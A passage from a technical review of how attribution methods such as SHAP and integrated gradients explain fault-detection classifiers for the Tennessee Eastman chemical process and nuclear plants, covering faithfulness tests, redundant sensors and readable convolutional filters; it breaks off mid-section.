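*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) included the valve positions. Its classifier was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory. The paper explained the classifier with SHAP and with integrated gradients, a method that gradually moves all the readings from the baseline to their present values and adds up each reading's effect along the way.

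For Fault 11, both methods gave the highest scores to the reactor temperature and the reactor's cooling-water valve, but SHAP ranked the temperature first and integrated gradients ranked the valve first. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the root cause would depend on the explanation method. Naming the valve would be especially misleading, because a sticking cooling-water valve is a separate fault (Fault 14) that needs a different repair.

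Gravanis and colleagues found that these two variables and the cooling water's outlet temperature were important for reactor faults in general, so a list of top sensors does little to help an operator tell these faults apart. The network can separate them by how the readings change over time, for instance whether they jump once or swing randomly. Gravanis and colleagues averaged each variable's scores over the first 100 samples after the fault began, which removes that information.

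The two methods' results differed more for Fault 8, a random variation in the composition of stream 4. The table shows their scores for five variables, normalised so that most other variables score slightly below zero.

| Variable | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compressor work | 5.04 | −0.18 |
| Separator cooling-water outlet temperature | 2.28 | −0.24 |
| Reactor cooling-water outlet temperature | 1.60 | 6.37 |
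| Reactor cooling-water valve | 0.85 | 1.62 |
| Stripper temperature | −3.19 | 0.27 |

Gravanis and colleagues prefer SHAP's ranking because its top two variables deviated further from normal. They argue that deviations should be largest near the root cause, since the control system absorbs the more distant ones. But a controller can also hold a nearby reading steady, as it does with the reactor temperature in Fault 4. The disturbance in Fault 8 enters the plant at the stripper, through stream 4, yet the stripper's temperature apparently counted against Fault 8 in the SHAP scores. The analysers for A, B and C in the reactor feed come closest to measuring the disturbed quantity, but their SHAP scores were near zero. The network identified Fault 8 with 99 percent accuracy, so it can evidently recognise the fault from its distant effects.

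### Why the scores do not trace causes

SHAP changes only the classifier's inputs, not the plant itself. If a lower temperature reading would reduce the score for Fault 11, that does not mean cooling the reactor would cure the fault, because the temperature of the incoming cooling water would still vary. Interventional SHAP also replaces the temperature reading without adjusting the valve reading to match, whereas in the plant the controller would move the valve when the temperature changed.

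dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025), in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, accept that SHAP only shows which variables matter for a prediction. They used it to rank the Tennessee Eastman variables and kept the top ten. They then ran five causal discovery algorithms, which use statistical patterns in data to draw arrows from causes to effects. The flows of cooling water to the condenser and the reactor were central in all five graphs, and the researchers take this agreement with SHAP as confirmation.

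The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The graphs contained only variables that SHAP had already selected, and none of these is the temperature of an incoming stream. The graphs are also acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows can return to its starting point, so they cannot represent a control loop in which the reactor temperature changes the valve and the valve changes the reactor temperature. Cooling flows may look central simply because the control system uses them to counter many different faults.

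The ten variables SHAP ranked highest held enough information to detect faults. A neural network retrained on only those ten matched the 87.2 percent accuracy of the network that used all 52, and balanced accuracy, which gives the normal and faulty classes equal weight, rose from 65.0 to 71.1 percent. This supports using SHAP to choose inputs, but it is not a deletion test, which would replace inputs to the original network without retraining it.

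SHAP is more likely to find the cause when the cause is itself an input, as with a broken or falsified instrument. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) describes a test on nuclear reactor signals in which the researchers knew which readings were false. A model predicted the neutron count from other signals, and SHAP explained the prediction error. The scores distinguished falsified signals, which had negative scores, from genuine ones, which scored near zero. But a display that listed only the largest positive scores would have missed the falsified signals.

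### Nuclear plant studies

The nuclear studies have no standard list of faults like the Tennessee Eastman one, and researchers mostly judge explanations by whether they make engineering sense. In *An interpretable convolutional neural network for nuclear power plant abnormal events*, Shin, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied DeepSHAP, saliency mapping and guided Grad-CAM to a network that recognises ten plant states. Saliency mapping measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input. Guided Grad-CAM combines such sensitivities with a map of the regions that mattered in a late layer of the network. The researchers averaged the results of the two best-performing methods and found that six parameters were enough to tell all ten states apart.

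All three methods are post-hoc, despite the word "interpretable" in the title. The six parameters give an operator fewer readings to check when only these ten states need to be considered. However, six readings that can each rise, fall or stay steady form 729 patterns, so it is unsurprising that some set of six can separate ten states. The result does not show that the same six would be enough for the hundreds of events in a full set of procedures, or that the original network relied on them alone.

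*Abnormal Diagnosis using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Power Plants* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that can also report when an event is unfamiliar. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, which reproduces familiar events well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large error therefore suggests that the classifier has not learned the event. The researchers simulated 20 abnormal events and trained this check on 16 of them. If an event passes the check, LightGBM, a model made of many decision trees, identifies it, and SHAP scores how much each reading contributed to the diagnosis. Another autoencoder, specific to that event, then checks whether the readings fit.

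SHAP explains only the LightGBM step, so an operator warned that an event is unfamiliar would not be told why. Park and colleagues chose their 46 input variables from the expected symptoms of the 20 events, so any sensor that SHAP ranked first would be an expected symptom of at least one of those events. Their worked example is an opened relief valve on the pressurizer, the kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island.

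Li, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder*, studied pipe breaks in the HPR1000, a Chinese pressurized water reactor. They simulated 356 breaks and recorded 38 parameters over 100 seconds of each break, which gave 7,600 readings per break. An autoencoder trained to cope with noisy and missing data compressed each break's readings into 128 numbers. A tree-based model then used those numbers to predict whether the break was in the hot or the cold pipe of the loop, and how large it was.

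Running SHAP on all 7,600 readings would have taken too long, so the researchers applied it only to the 128 compressed numbers. To get back to the sensors, they replaced 20 readings of one sensor at a time with a fixed value and measured how the compressed numbers changed. Their score for sensor *m* is

importance of *m* = Σ*ₙ* Σ*ᵢ* change(*m*, *n*, *i*) × φ*ᵢ*

where *n* is a block of 20 readings, *i* is one of the compressed numbers, and φ*ᵢ* is the SHAP importance of that number. They computed φ*ᵢ* from absolute scores, averaged over all the breaks and combined for both tasks. An operator therefore could not tell whether a sensor mattered for the location of the break or for its size, or whether its reading counted for or against the diagnosis.

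Li, Qiu and colleagues calculated sensor scores for eight breaks, all between 9.1 and 9.7 centimetres wide. The water levels in the reactor vessel, the steam generator and the pressurizer ranked highest. The average temperature of loop 2 ranked fifth, ahead of the same measurement in loop 1, although every simulated break was in loop 1. An operator who used the ranking to locate the break would go to loop 2, which was intact. To validate the ranking, the researchers plotted the top five parameters and showed that they behave differently in different breaks, but they did not show that lower-ranked parameters differ less.

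Najar and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Nuclear Power Plant Safety and Reliability*, used ten simulated readings to classify breaks as small, medium or large. Steam generator pressure had the highest SHAP score. They consider this sensible because losing coolant makes it harder to remove heat through the steam generators, which raises the pressure there. But three of their inputs, the hot-leg, cold-leg and average coolant temperatures, largely repeat one another. SHAP may have divided the credit for temperature among the three, and they might have ranked first if scored as a group.

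Liu and Macián-Juan, in *Attention Mechanisms Based Advancing Interpretable Machine Learning Method*, use SHAP results to help train a second network, whose attention mechanism learns how much weight to give each input. They report better diagnoses on simulated faults. If the second network gives more weight to the sensors that SHAP ranked highest, this does not independently confirm the ranking, because the ranking helped train it.

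### Agreement with engineers

An engineer's approval of a SHAP ranking is weak evidence if the engineer could easily have approved a wrong ranking too. Li, Peng and colleagues had one correct sensor in mind for each fault before they computed any scores, so their method could have failed. Najar and Wang interpreted the ranking after they had seen it, and their check would have caught very few wrong rankings. A large loss of coolant affects nearly all of their ten inputs, so an engineer could have justified coolant pressure or pressurizer level in first place at least as easily as steam generator pressure.

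Engineers also disagree about which sensors should rank highest for a given fault. Li, Peng and colleagues treat the stripper temperature as the correct answer for Fault 10, while Gravanis and colleagues list that fault among those that directly affect the reactor. A ranking led by reactor sensors would therefore be wrong by the first study's standard but right by the second's.

Disagreement between SHAP's ranking and engineers' judgment is more informative than agreement. If engineers see no plausible connection between the top-ranked sensor and the fault, the network may be using a quirk of the simulator, the explanation may be wrong, or the engineers may have overlooked a real side effect. Each possibility is worth investigating before anyone installs the classifier.

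A ranking of symptoms can still help an operator even if it doesn't identify the cause, because the operator can check a highly ranked symptom against the entry conditions for the diagnosed fault. The display should therefore call the sensors evidence for the diagnosis and avoid the words "root cause".

### Faults and errors left unexplained

Most of the studies explain only a small part of what their classifiers do. For example, *An explainable artificial intelligence based approach* (Bhakte, Pakkiriswamy and Srinivasan, 2022) used a Shapley-based method with normal operation as the baseline, but Gravanis and colleagues point out that the paper covered only six Tennessee Eastman faults, which most classifiers recognise easily.

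| Study | Faults or states | Diagnoses explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li, Peng and colleagues | 10 Tennessee Eastman faults and normal running | Faults 10 and 11 |
| Gravanis and colleagues | Tennessee Eastman faults, 18 of them grouped by plant area | Averages by fault, with Faults 8 and 11 in detail |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 17 Tennessee Eastman faults | Averages by fault, correct diagnoses only |
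| dos Santos and colleagues | Tennessee Eastman faults | One ranking for all faults together |
| Park and colleagues | 20 abnormal events | One event shown |
| Li, Qiu and colleagues | Location and size of pipe breaks | Eight breaks of similar size |
| Najar and Wang (2024) | Three sizes of pipe break | Overall ranking and one sample |

None of these studies compares the top-ranked sensor for each of the 20 Tennessee Eastman faults with the quantity that the simulation disturbed. This comparison is possible for the 15 faults whose causes are given in the fault list. The studies also don't explain a fault classifier's diagnoses of data recorded at an operating plant.

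Wrong diagnoses receive even less attention. Agarwal and colleagues averaged only over correct ones, which was reasonable because they wanted to find and remove inputs that the network didn't need. But an operator also sees explanations of wrong diagnoses, and these averages don't show what those look like. Najar and Wang's 2024 classifier mistook medium breaks for large ones 206 times, and the one sample they explain in detail does not address this confusion.

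*Explainable AI Models for Enhancing Operator Reliability During Reactor Design-Based Accidents* (2026), a later study by the same two researchers, does explain misclassified cases. They classified accidents from the concentrations of radioactive substances, preferred a random forest (another model made of many decision trees), and checked the reasons for its errors against engineering principles. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Human Error Detection* (2024), Reddy, Gursel and colleagues apply SHAP to a model's uncertainty instead of its answer, to find the readings that contribute to that uncertainty. An operator with a doubtful diagnosis could check the instruments that gave those readings first.

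## When do attribution scores misreport what the model relied on?

Engineers can look up which disturbance caused a simulated fault, but they have no comparable record of which readings a network relied on to diagnose it. Researchers therefore test the faithfulness of attribution scores indirectly, by removing the highest-scored inputs, scrambling the network's weights, creating artificial data with a known reason for the diagnosis, or comparing several attribution methods. All of these tests can mislead, and a common reason in plants is that several instruments measure the same quantity.

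### Two level transmitters

Suppose two transmitters measure the water level in one tank, and a classifier reports a leak if either of them reads low. Both now read low, so the output is 1. In the baseline both read normal, and the output is 0. Switching the first transmitter from its baseline reading to its current one raises the output from 0 to 1, and switching the second then adds nothing. Each transmitter comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets a Shapley score of 0.5.

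An operator who distrusts one transmitter may ask whether the diagnosis would still hold if that sensor were faulty. It would, because the other transmitter is enough by itself, but a score of 0.5 out of 1 suggests that half the evidence would disappear.

Now suppose the classifier reports a leak only if both transmitters read low. Neither low reading raises the output without the other, so the scores are again 0.5 and 0.5. This time a fault in either transmitter would change the diagnosis.

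| Classifier reports a leak if | Score of each transmitter | Output without one transmitter | Output without both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| either reads low | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| both read low | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are correct in both cases, but the operator is asking a broader question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that the effect of changing one input is only one of the contributions that a Shapley score averages. A simpler way to answer the operator is to set the suspect transmitter to a normal reading and rerun the classifier. The two transmitters' readings then disagree, which rarely happens in training data, but a real transmitter fault would make them disagree too.

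Plants often measure an important quantity with three or four duplicate channels, so that one failure cannot disable a safety system or set it off. Suppose a classifier has learned to report a leak when at least two of four level channels read low, and all four read low. Each channel gets an attribution score of 0.25, even though the diagnosis would be the same without any two of them. Each channel's score also shrinks as the number of channels grows, so a display of the top few sensors might omit the level channels.

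Under the conditional rule, a duplicate sensor also changes the scores of other sensors. For example, the spare level gauge raised the radiation score from 0.65 to 0.70. In the general formula from Kumar and colleagues, if the inputs are *A* and *B*, *A*'s score is half its effect alone plus half its effect when *B* is present. Adding an exact copy of *B* changes the weights to one third for *A*'s effect alone and two thirds for its effect when *B* is present.

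Kumar and colleagues also discuss a case in which two causes are interchangeable and a third is essential. Beetles with either of two mutations grow long wings at a certain temperature, and one such beetle has both mutations. People prefer to explain its wings by the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. The Shapley formula gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. This ranks the temperature first, but a reader can't tell from the scores that the temperature was essential and neither mutation was.

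### Deletion tests

A deletion test replaces the highest-scored inputs, a few at a time, and measures how far the output falls. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall early. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, also delete inputs in the reverse order and compare the two results:

degradation score = average over all steps of (output when the lowest-scored inputs go first − output when the highest-scored inputs go first)

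The result lies between −1 and 1. Zero means the ranking did no better than its reverse, and a negative value means it did worse.

When a classifier needs only one of several redundant transmitters to read low, deleting the sensor with the highest score doesn't change the output. An engineer who tests only that deletion would wrongly conclude that the scores are unfaithful. If the classifier needs two of four channels to read low, the output doesn't change until the third is deleted. Deleting all channels for the same quantity at once avoids this error, and plant drawings show which channels to group.

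A related measure, infidelity, compares the change that the scores predict with the change that actually occurs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives the definition, which in simplified form is

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) credits the infidelity measure to Yeh and colleagues. Suppose we remove one transmitter, the other, or both, with equal probability. Scores of 0.5 each predict falls in the output of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, but if either transmitter alone is enough to maintain the output, the actual falls are 0, 0 and 1. The infidelity is 0.17. Scores of 1/3 each would reduce it to 0.11, although they would no longer add up to the output. No pair of scores can bring it to zero, because one number per sensor cannot represent this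 redundancy.

The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the deleted readings. Baer and colleagues tested five attribution methods on four sets of time series, including engine noise and sensor recordings from silicon-wafer production. Occlusion, one of the methods, covers part of a signal and records how the output changes. On the wafer data, its rankings for one network had a degradation score of 0.33 when local averages replaced the deleted values and −0.16 when random noise did. For a network trained on engine recordings, the rankings from GradientSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, scored 0.15 with zeros and −0.03 with noise. Each comparison used the same network and rankings, so only the replacement rule can explain the difference.

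Deletion also worked much better for some classes than for others. On one engine dataset, it lowered the output for one class and barely affected the other. Baer and colleagues suspect that networks learn to associate certain replacement values with a particular class. If plant engineers replace readings with those of a healthy plant, the score for "normal operation" is unlikely to fall much, however faithful the explanation. Baer and colleagues propose subtracting half the difference between two classes' degradation scores from the average. For occlusion on that engine dataset, with zeros as replacements, this cut the score from 0.103 to 0.015. Engineers with a long fault list would learn more from a separate score for each fault.

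*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes a more careful design that uses three replacement rules and includes random and reversed rankings as controls. The random ranking matters because a fragile network may lose accuracy whichever inputs are removed.

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (2026), a study of energy systems, defines "fidelity" by how closely the SHAP scores and the baseline output add up to the model's output. This measure doesn't test whether the scores reflect what the model relied on, because a method could give all the credit to a gauge the classifier ignores and still get a perfect score if the total was right.

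### Planted reasons

Researchers can also build artificial data in which they know what distinguishes the classes. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) hid a shape, such as a pulse or a sine wave, at a random place in 150 steps of noise. Both classes contained the same shape, but its height or length differed between them. They trained two kinds of convolutional network on eight such datasets, then checked whether three attribution methods highlighted the hidden shape and ran deletion tests on the same explanations.

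The two checks gave conflicting results. The explanations located the hidden shape better for the class with the taller or longer shape in seven of the eight datasets, but the other class scored better in deletion tests in six. Within each dataset and class, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. An engineer could therefore choose an attribution method because it does well in deletion tests and still get explanations that point to the wrong part of the signal.

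However, the network may not use all of the reason planted in the data. Baer and colleagues note that a network might recognise a raised section of signal from its edges alone. An explanation that highlighted only the edges would then be faithful but score badly for missing the middle. The study used single signals and did not test SHAP.

*AnchorMoE* (2026) uses data closer to a plant's, with four channels and several kinds of distraction. In one dataset, a short pattern identifies the class, but a weak shift along the whole of another channel also depends on the class. The answer key leaves out the shift, so if a network used it, a faithful explanation would look wrong. The test also covers only correctly classified cases, so it cannot show how the explanations behave when the diagnosis is wrong.

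Engineers could test an explanation method in a plant simulator by adding a small, artificial offset to one sensor in every training run of one fault. After training, they would first change that sensor's reading directly to confirm that the network responds to it. If the network responds but the explanation leaves out the sensor, the explanation method has failed.

### Randomized weights

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested this on saliency maps, which are meant to mark the parts of an image that mattered to the output. They replaced trained weights with random ones and computed the maps again. They randomized all the layers at once, one after another until all were random, and one at a time with the others left trained. A map that looks much the same afterward cannot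 be showing much of what the network learned.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a companion test in which researchers retrain the network on shuffled labels. They compare the attribution maps from before and after retraining, using both rank correlation and visual similarity measures, because two maps can look alike but rank the pixels differently.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM's late-layer maps changed a great deal, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps changed little. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works backwards from the output. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls both guided methods "essentially edge detectors". Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, so it also highlights edges.

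Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Agarwal and colleagues used on the Tennessee Eastman process, also does poorly on this test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows the method's map of a bird photograph, and the bird is still visible after several blocks of layers are given random weights.

These results matter for Shin, Bae and colleagues' nuclear study, which included guided Grad-CAM among its three methods. An array of plant readings contains sharp differences between neighbouring cells, and guided Grad-CAM might highlight those whatever the network had learned. But the results on photographs are not conclusive, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task. Its tests used images with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and separate networks trained to recognise one or the other.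 Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object for each network. When a photograph contains only one object, a trained and a random network may produce similar maps because there is little else to highlight.

Engineers would therefore need to repeat the test on their own network and data. Passing it proves little, because a method that returned random scores would also pass. SHAP scores are very unlikely to fail, because the total they divide among the inputs changes with the weights.

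### Irrelevant inputs with high scores

Some objections to SHAP rest on models small enough to check by hand. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Both inputs are now 1. As long as input 1 stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of input 2. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Fixing only input 1 at 1 raises the average to 1, and fixing only input 2 at 1 raises it to 1.25. Input 1 adds 0.25 when it is fixed first and subtracts 0.25 when it is fixed second, so its Shapley score is 0. Input 2 adds 0.5 when it is fixed first and nothing when it is fixed second, so its score is 0.25.

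The conditional and interventional rules agree here because the inputs are independent, so choosing between them does not help. A single baseline of two zeros does not help either. It gives input 1 a score of 0.5 and input 2 a score of 1.

Huang and Marques-Silva listed four ways Shapley values can mislead in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), including zero scores for inputs that matter and non-zero scores for inputs that do not. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they proved that, for any number of variables, there are yes-or-no functions in which an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one. They call an input relevant if it belongs to a set of readings that guarantees the output when held fixed, but would not if any reading were removed from the set. The proof does not establish how often trained classifiers behave like these functions.

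*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes too far in concluding that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed". Input 2 scores 0.25 because it would matter if input 1 were unknown, and SHAP includes those cases in its average. This is a reasonable answer to why the output is 1 rather than 0.75. But an operator who has both readings wants to know which of them the current diagnosis depends on, and the scores are misleading for that purpose.

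*The Explanation Game* (2025), a later paper by the same group, is less sweeping and attributes the failures solely to the value function, the rule that assigns an output when some inputs are absent. Létoffé and colleagues prefer a value function that gives a set of inputs the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this function, the Shapley formula correctly gives input 1 a score of 1 and input 2 a score of 0.

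The new value function gives the two level transmitters 0.5 each, whether either is enough to trigger the diagnosis or both are necessary. In the first case each transmitter guarantees the diagnosis alone, while in the second only the pair does. The sets of inputs are more useful than the scores because they distinguish these cases. Létoffé and colleagues define a contrastive explanation as a smallest set of inputs whose change could alter the prediction. If either transmitter is enough, the only such set contains both. If both are necessary, each transmitter forms its own set, so the operator can see that one faulty instrument could overturn the diagnosis.

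The new scores can be hard to calculate. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the repaired value functions are at least as hard to compute as the original one. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues check only whether a set of features guarantees the prediction within a sample of inputs. If that sample were recorded plant data, few other entries would match a pressure reading to the last decimal, so a single sensor could seem to guarantee the diagnosis because no entry contradicted it.

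Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from their tool, nuSHAP, with those from the standard SHAP software on 11 datasets. They used an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three inputs. Average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers but 0.00 for a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits. They report "essentially no correlation" overall, but that does not fit the results on the smaller datasets. The digit result is less surprising than it looks, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and two methods can easily rank different ones highest.

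### Small changes in a reading

When an instrument drifts rather than fails, the operator wants to know whether a slightly different reading would strengthen or weaken the diagnosis, which a SHAP score doesn't show. Suppose charging flow has risen from a baseline of 10 units to 14, and two models that use only this reading both give a leak score of 0.1 at 10 and 0.9 at 14. Charging flow gets a SHAP score of 0.8 in both, but one model's leak score may still be rising at 14, while the other's peaked at 13 and is falling.

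In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem based on this idea. It applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness, also called local accuracy, requires the scores to add up correctly. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

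The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and has to choose between two possible behaviours of the model near the current reading, such as rising or falling. For any rule that person adopts,

guaranteed rate of recognising one behaviour + guaranteed rate of recognising the other ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also achieves a total of 1. The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any attribution score, some model has both, because the score also depends on the model's behaviour far from the current reading, which can be chosen to produce that score.

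The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the family of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are generally flexible enough, but linear models are not, and SHAP describes those correctly. The theorem also concerns the worst case among all models in the family, so networks trained on real data may be easier to interpret.

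Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, none from industrial plants. They moved one input at a time up and down by a tenth of its range and checked whether its attribution score predicted the effect on the network's output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, where the models were convolutional networks, every method was close to guessing.

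Attribution scores can hide how sensitive a model is to drift in its inputs. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero, and find that all the inputs get equal scores whatever their size. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input scores 0.5. A drift of 0.1 in the smaller input doubles the output, while the same drift in the larger one changes it by 1 percent.

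Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with changed inputs instead of inferring its behaviour from attribution scores. In their example, checking whether a model responds to small joint changes in ten inputs takes about 20,000 runs. Varying one input at a time takes far fewer runs for the same number of inputs. For Lee and colleagues' 1,004 plant parameters, trying 20 alternative values of each would take 20,080 runs per diagnosis, which is manageable for such a small network.

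### Retraining and rival methods

Retraining a network on the same data can change how attribution scores rank its inputs. If two sensors carry nearly the same information, one network may rely on the first and an equally accurate network on the second. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that in this case no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of inputs in order. Any fixed order of the two sensors would contradict one of the networks. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. For a pair of interchangeable inputs, the order can flip in up to half of retrainings.

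Despite this instability, each ranking may be faithful to its own network, but engineers have to check the explanations again whenever they retrain the classifier. Caraker and colleagues measure importance averaged over many predictions, so their figures do not show how often the explanation of a single diagnosis would change.

They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models, which they report brings the rate of flips below 1 percent and gives interchangeable inputs equal scores. But the average describes the group of models, so if the control room runs only one of them, the averaged scores may credit a sensor that this network hardly uses. Running all the models and averaging their diagnoses as well would make the explanation match the system in use.

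Scores can also change when the readings barely do. The energy study that defined "fidelity" by addition also measured stability, by slightly disturbing an input and comparing the new scores with the old. The scores were stable for its fault detection models but highly sensitive to small changes for a neural network for energy. An unstable explanation can be faithful if the network's output changes just as sharply. In that case, the operator should be cautious about the diagnosis as well as the explanation.

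Attribution methods can disagree about the same network. Besides Fault 8, Gravanis and colleagues found differences between SHAP and integrated gradients for Faults 12, 18 and 20. At most one of two different rankings can be the right answer to the same question, but the disagreement doesn't show which one to discard. Agreement is also weak evidence that the scores are right, because both methods divide up the same total change from a baseline, so a poor baseline could distort both in the same way.

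Two importance rankings can disagree without either being wrong. Maged and colleagues simulated 1,000 fault records with ten features, two of which were combinations of others. A random forest's importance ranking differed notably from the ranking by LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. But the forest's ranking covered the whole dataset and LIME's covered a single case, so the two need not match.

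### Checks before installation

For a control room, the most serious of these failures is that scores do not distinguish a sensor the diagnosis depends on from one it could do without. Operators often have to decide whether to believe a single instrument, and a wrong decision could lead them to abandon a sound diagnosis or keep one that rests on a broken gauge. Engineers can check for this problem by simulating each fault, failing every sensor alone and then every group of redundant channels, and recording which failures change the diagnosis. Testing all pairs of Lee and colleagues' 1,004 parameters would take 503,506 combinations, but engineers can use the plant drawings to narrow the search to the pairs that matter most.

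Engineers can easily detect instability across retraining by training several networks and comparing their explanations. Its importance depends on which sensors change rank. A swap between two gauges on the same vessel does the operator no harm, but a swap between charging flow and steam-side radiation may draw the operator's attention to a different procedure. The weight-randomization test is also easy to run, and engineers can use it before choosing an explanation method.

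Deletion tests on correct diagnoses are not enough. Engineers can also run them on wrong diagnoses of simulated events, such as the false coolant pump fault in Lee and colleagues' longer runs. They cannot test explanations of events that nobody has thought to simulate. During such an event, operators could still rerun the classifier without a suspect instrument's readings, but a diagnosis that does not change may be wrong for other reasons.

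## Can a convolutional network be built so that its reasons are readable?

With a post-hoc explanation, engineers have to check the explanation as well as the network. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people making high-stakes decisions should instead use models they can read directly. Several research groups have designed convolutional networks with this aim, some for rotating machines and some for chemical plants. An engineer can read parts of these networks, such as which frequencies a filter lets through, but not how the later layers turn those parts into a diagnosis.

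### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a model in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and users cannot tell which. An explanation may also reproduce a model's outputs from inputs the model does not use. Her example is COMPAS, a program that predicts for US courts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS could have produced the same pattern from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Similarly, a rule that uses the spare level gauge could reproduce the diagnoses of a classifier that uses only the main one.

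This objection applies to explanations that imitate a model's outputs, which exact SHAP scores don't do. But SHAP scores do leave out important information. Two level transmitters got the same scores whether the diagnosis needed only one of them or both. Rudin also objects to such omissions. In her example, the regions highlighted to explain an image classifier's output look nearly the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so they don't explain why the network chose the dog.

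Operators also have information that the classifier lacks, for example that a technician is recalibrating a radiation monitor. Rudin points out that people can combine such information with a model's output more easily if they can see which information the model has already used.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data whose inputs already have a clear meaning. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Being able to interpret the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find and correct problems in the data. Her argument may apply to plant pressures and flows, which have clear meanings, unlike single values from a vibration signal.

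A network can have readable parts and still make decisions that nobody can follow. Rudin describes a spectrum, from models in which a person understands how all the variables act together to models with only light constraints on their form. Most convolutional networks that their designers call interpretable are close to the lightly constrained end. In WaveletKernelNet, for example, the readable layer contains 200 of the network's 45,301 learned parameters.

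### Filters with two cut-off frequencies

Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, designed a network that identifies people by their voices. Its first layer consists of band-pass filters, which let through the frequencies between a lower and an upper cut-off and weaken the rest. An ordinary network learns every weight in a filter separately. SincNet learns only the two cut-offs, *f*₁ and *f*₂, and calculates the weights from them:

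weight(*n*) = 2*f*₂ sinc(2π*f*₂*n*) − 2*f*₁ sinc(2π*f*₁*n*), where sinc(*x*) = sin(*x*)/*x*

Here *n* counts samples from the middle of the filter, and the cut-offs are fractions of the sampling rate. The first term passes frequencies below *f*₂, and the second removes those below *f*₁.

Suppose a vibration sensor takes 12,000 samples a second and a filter has learned cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.30 of that rate. The filter passes frequencies from 3,000 to 3,600 Hz. An engineer can understand that range, but not the filter's weights, which begin 0.100, −0.016, −0.094, 0.044 and 0.076 from the middle outward. Ravanelli and Bengio used 80 filters with 251 weights each. Their first layer learned only the two cut-offs for each filter, or 160 numbers instead of 20,080.

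After training on speech, the filters together responded most strongly in three frequency ranges, around the pitch of the human voice, around 500 Hz, and between 900 and 1,400 Hz. Vowels have strong resonances in the two higher ranges. An ordinary network's filters showed no clear peaks like these. The match with speech frequencies is good evidence that the layer had adapted to voices, because phoneticians already knew these frequencies and the filters could have settled on others.

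The cut-offs do not show how much each band affects the network's output. In Ravanelli and Bengio's design, the later layers set the strength of each filter and can amplify its output or ignore it. A filter with a limited number of weights also lets through some frequencies outside its band, so a reader cannot be sure that those frequencies had no effect.

### Wavelets and time-frequency filters

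Damaged bearings and gears produce short bursts of vibration rather than steady tones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *WaveletKernelNet*, therefore built the first layer from wavelets, short waves that die away. The network learns a scale *s*, which stretches or squeezes the wavelet, and a shift *u*, which moves it in time:

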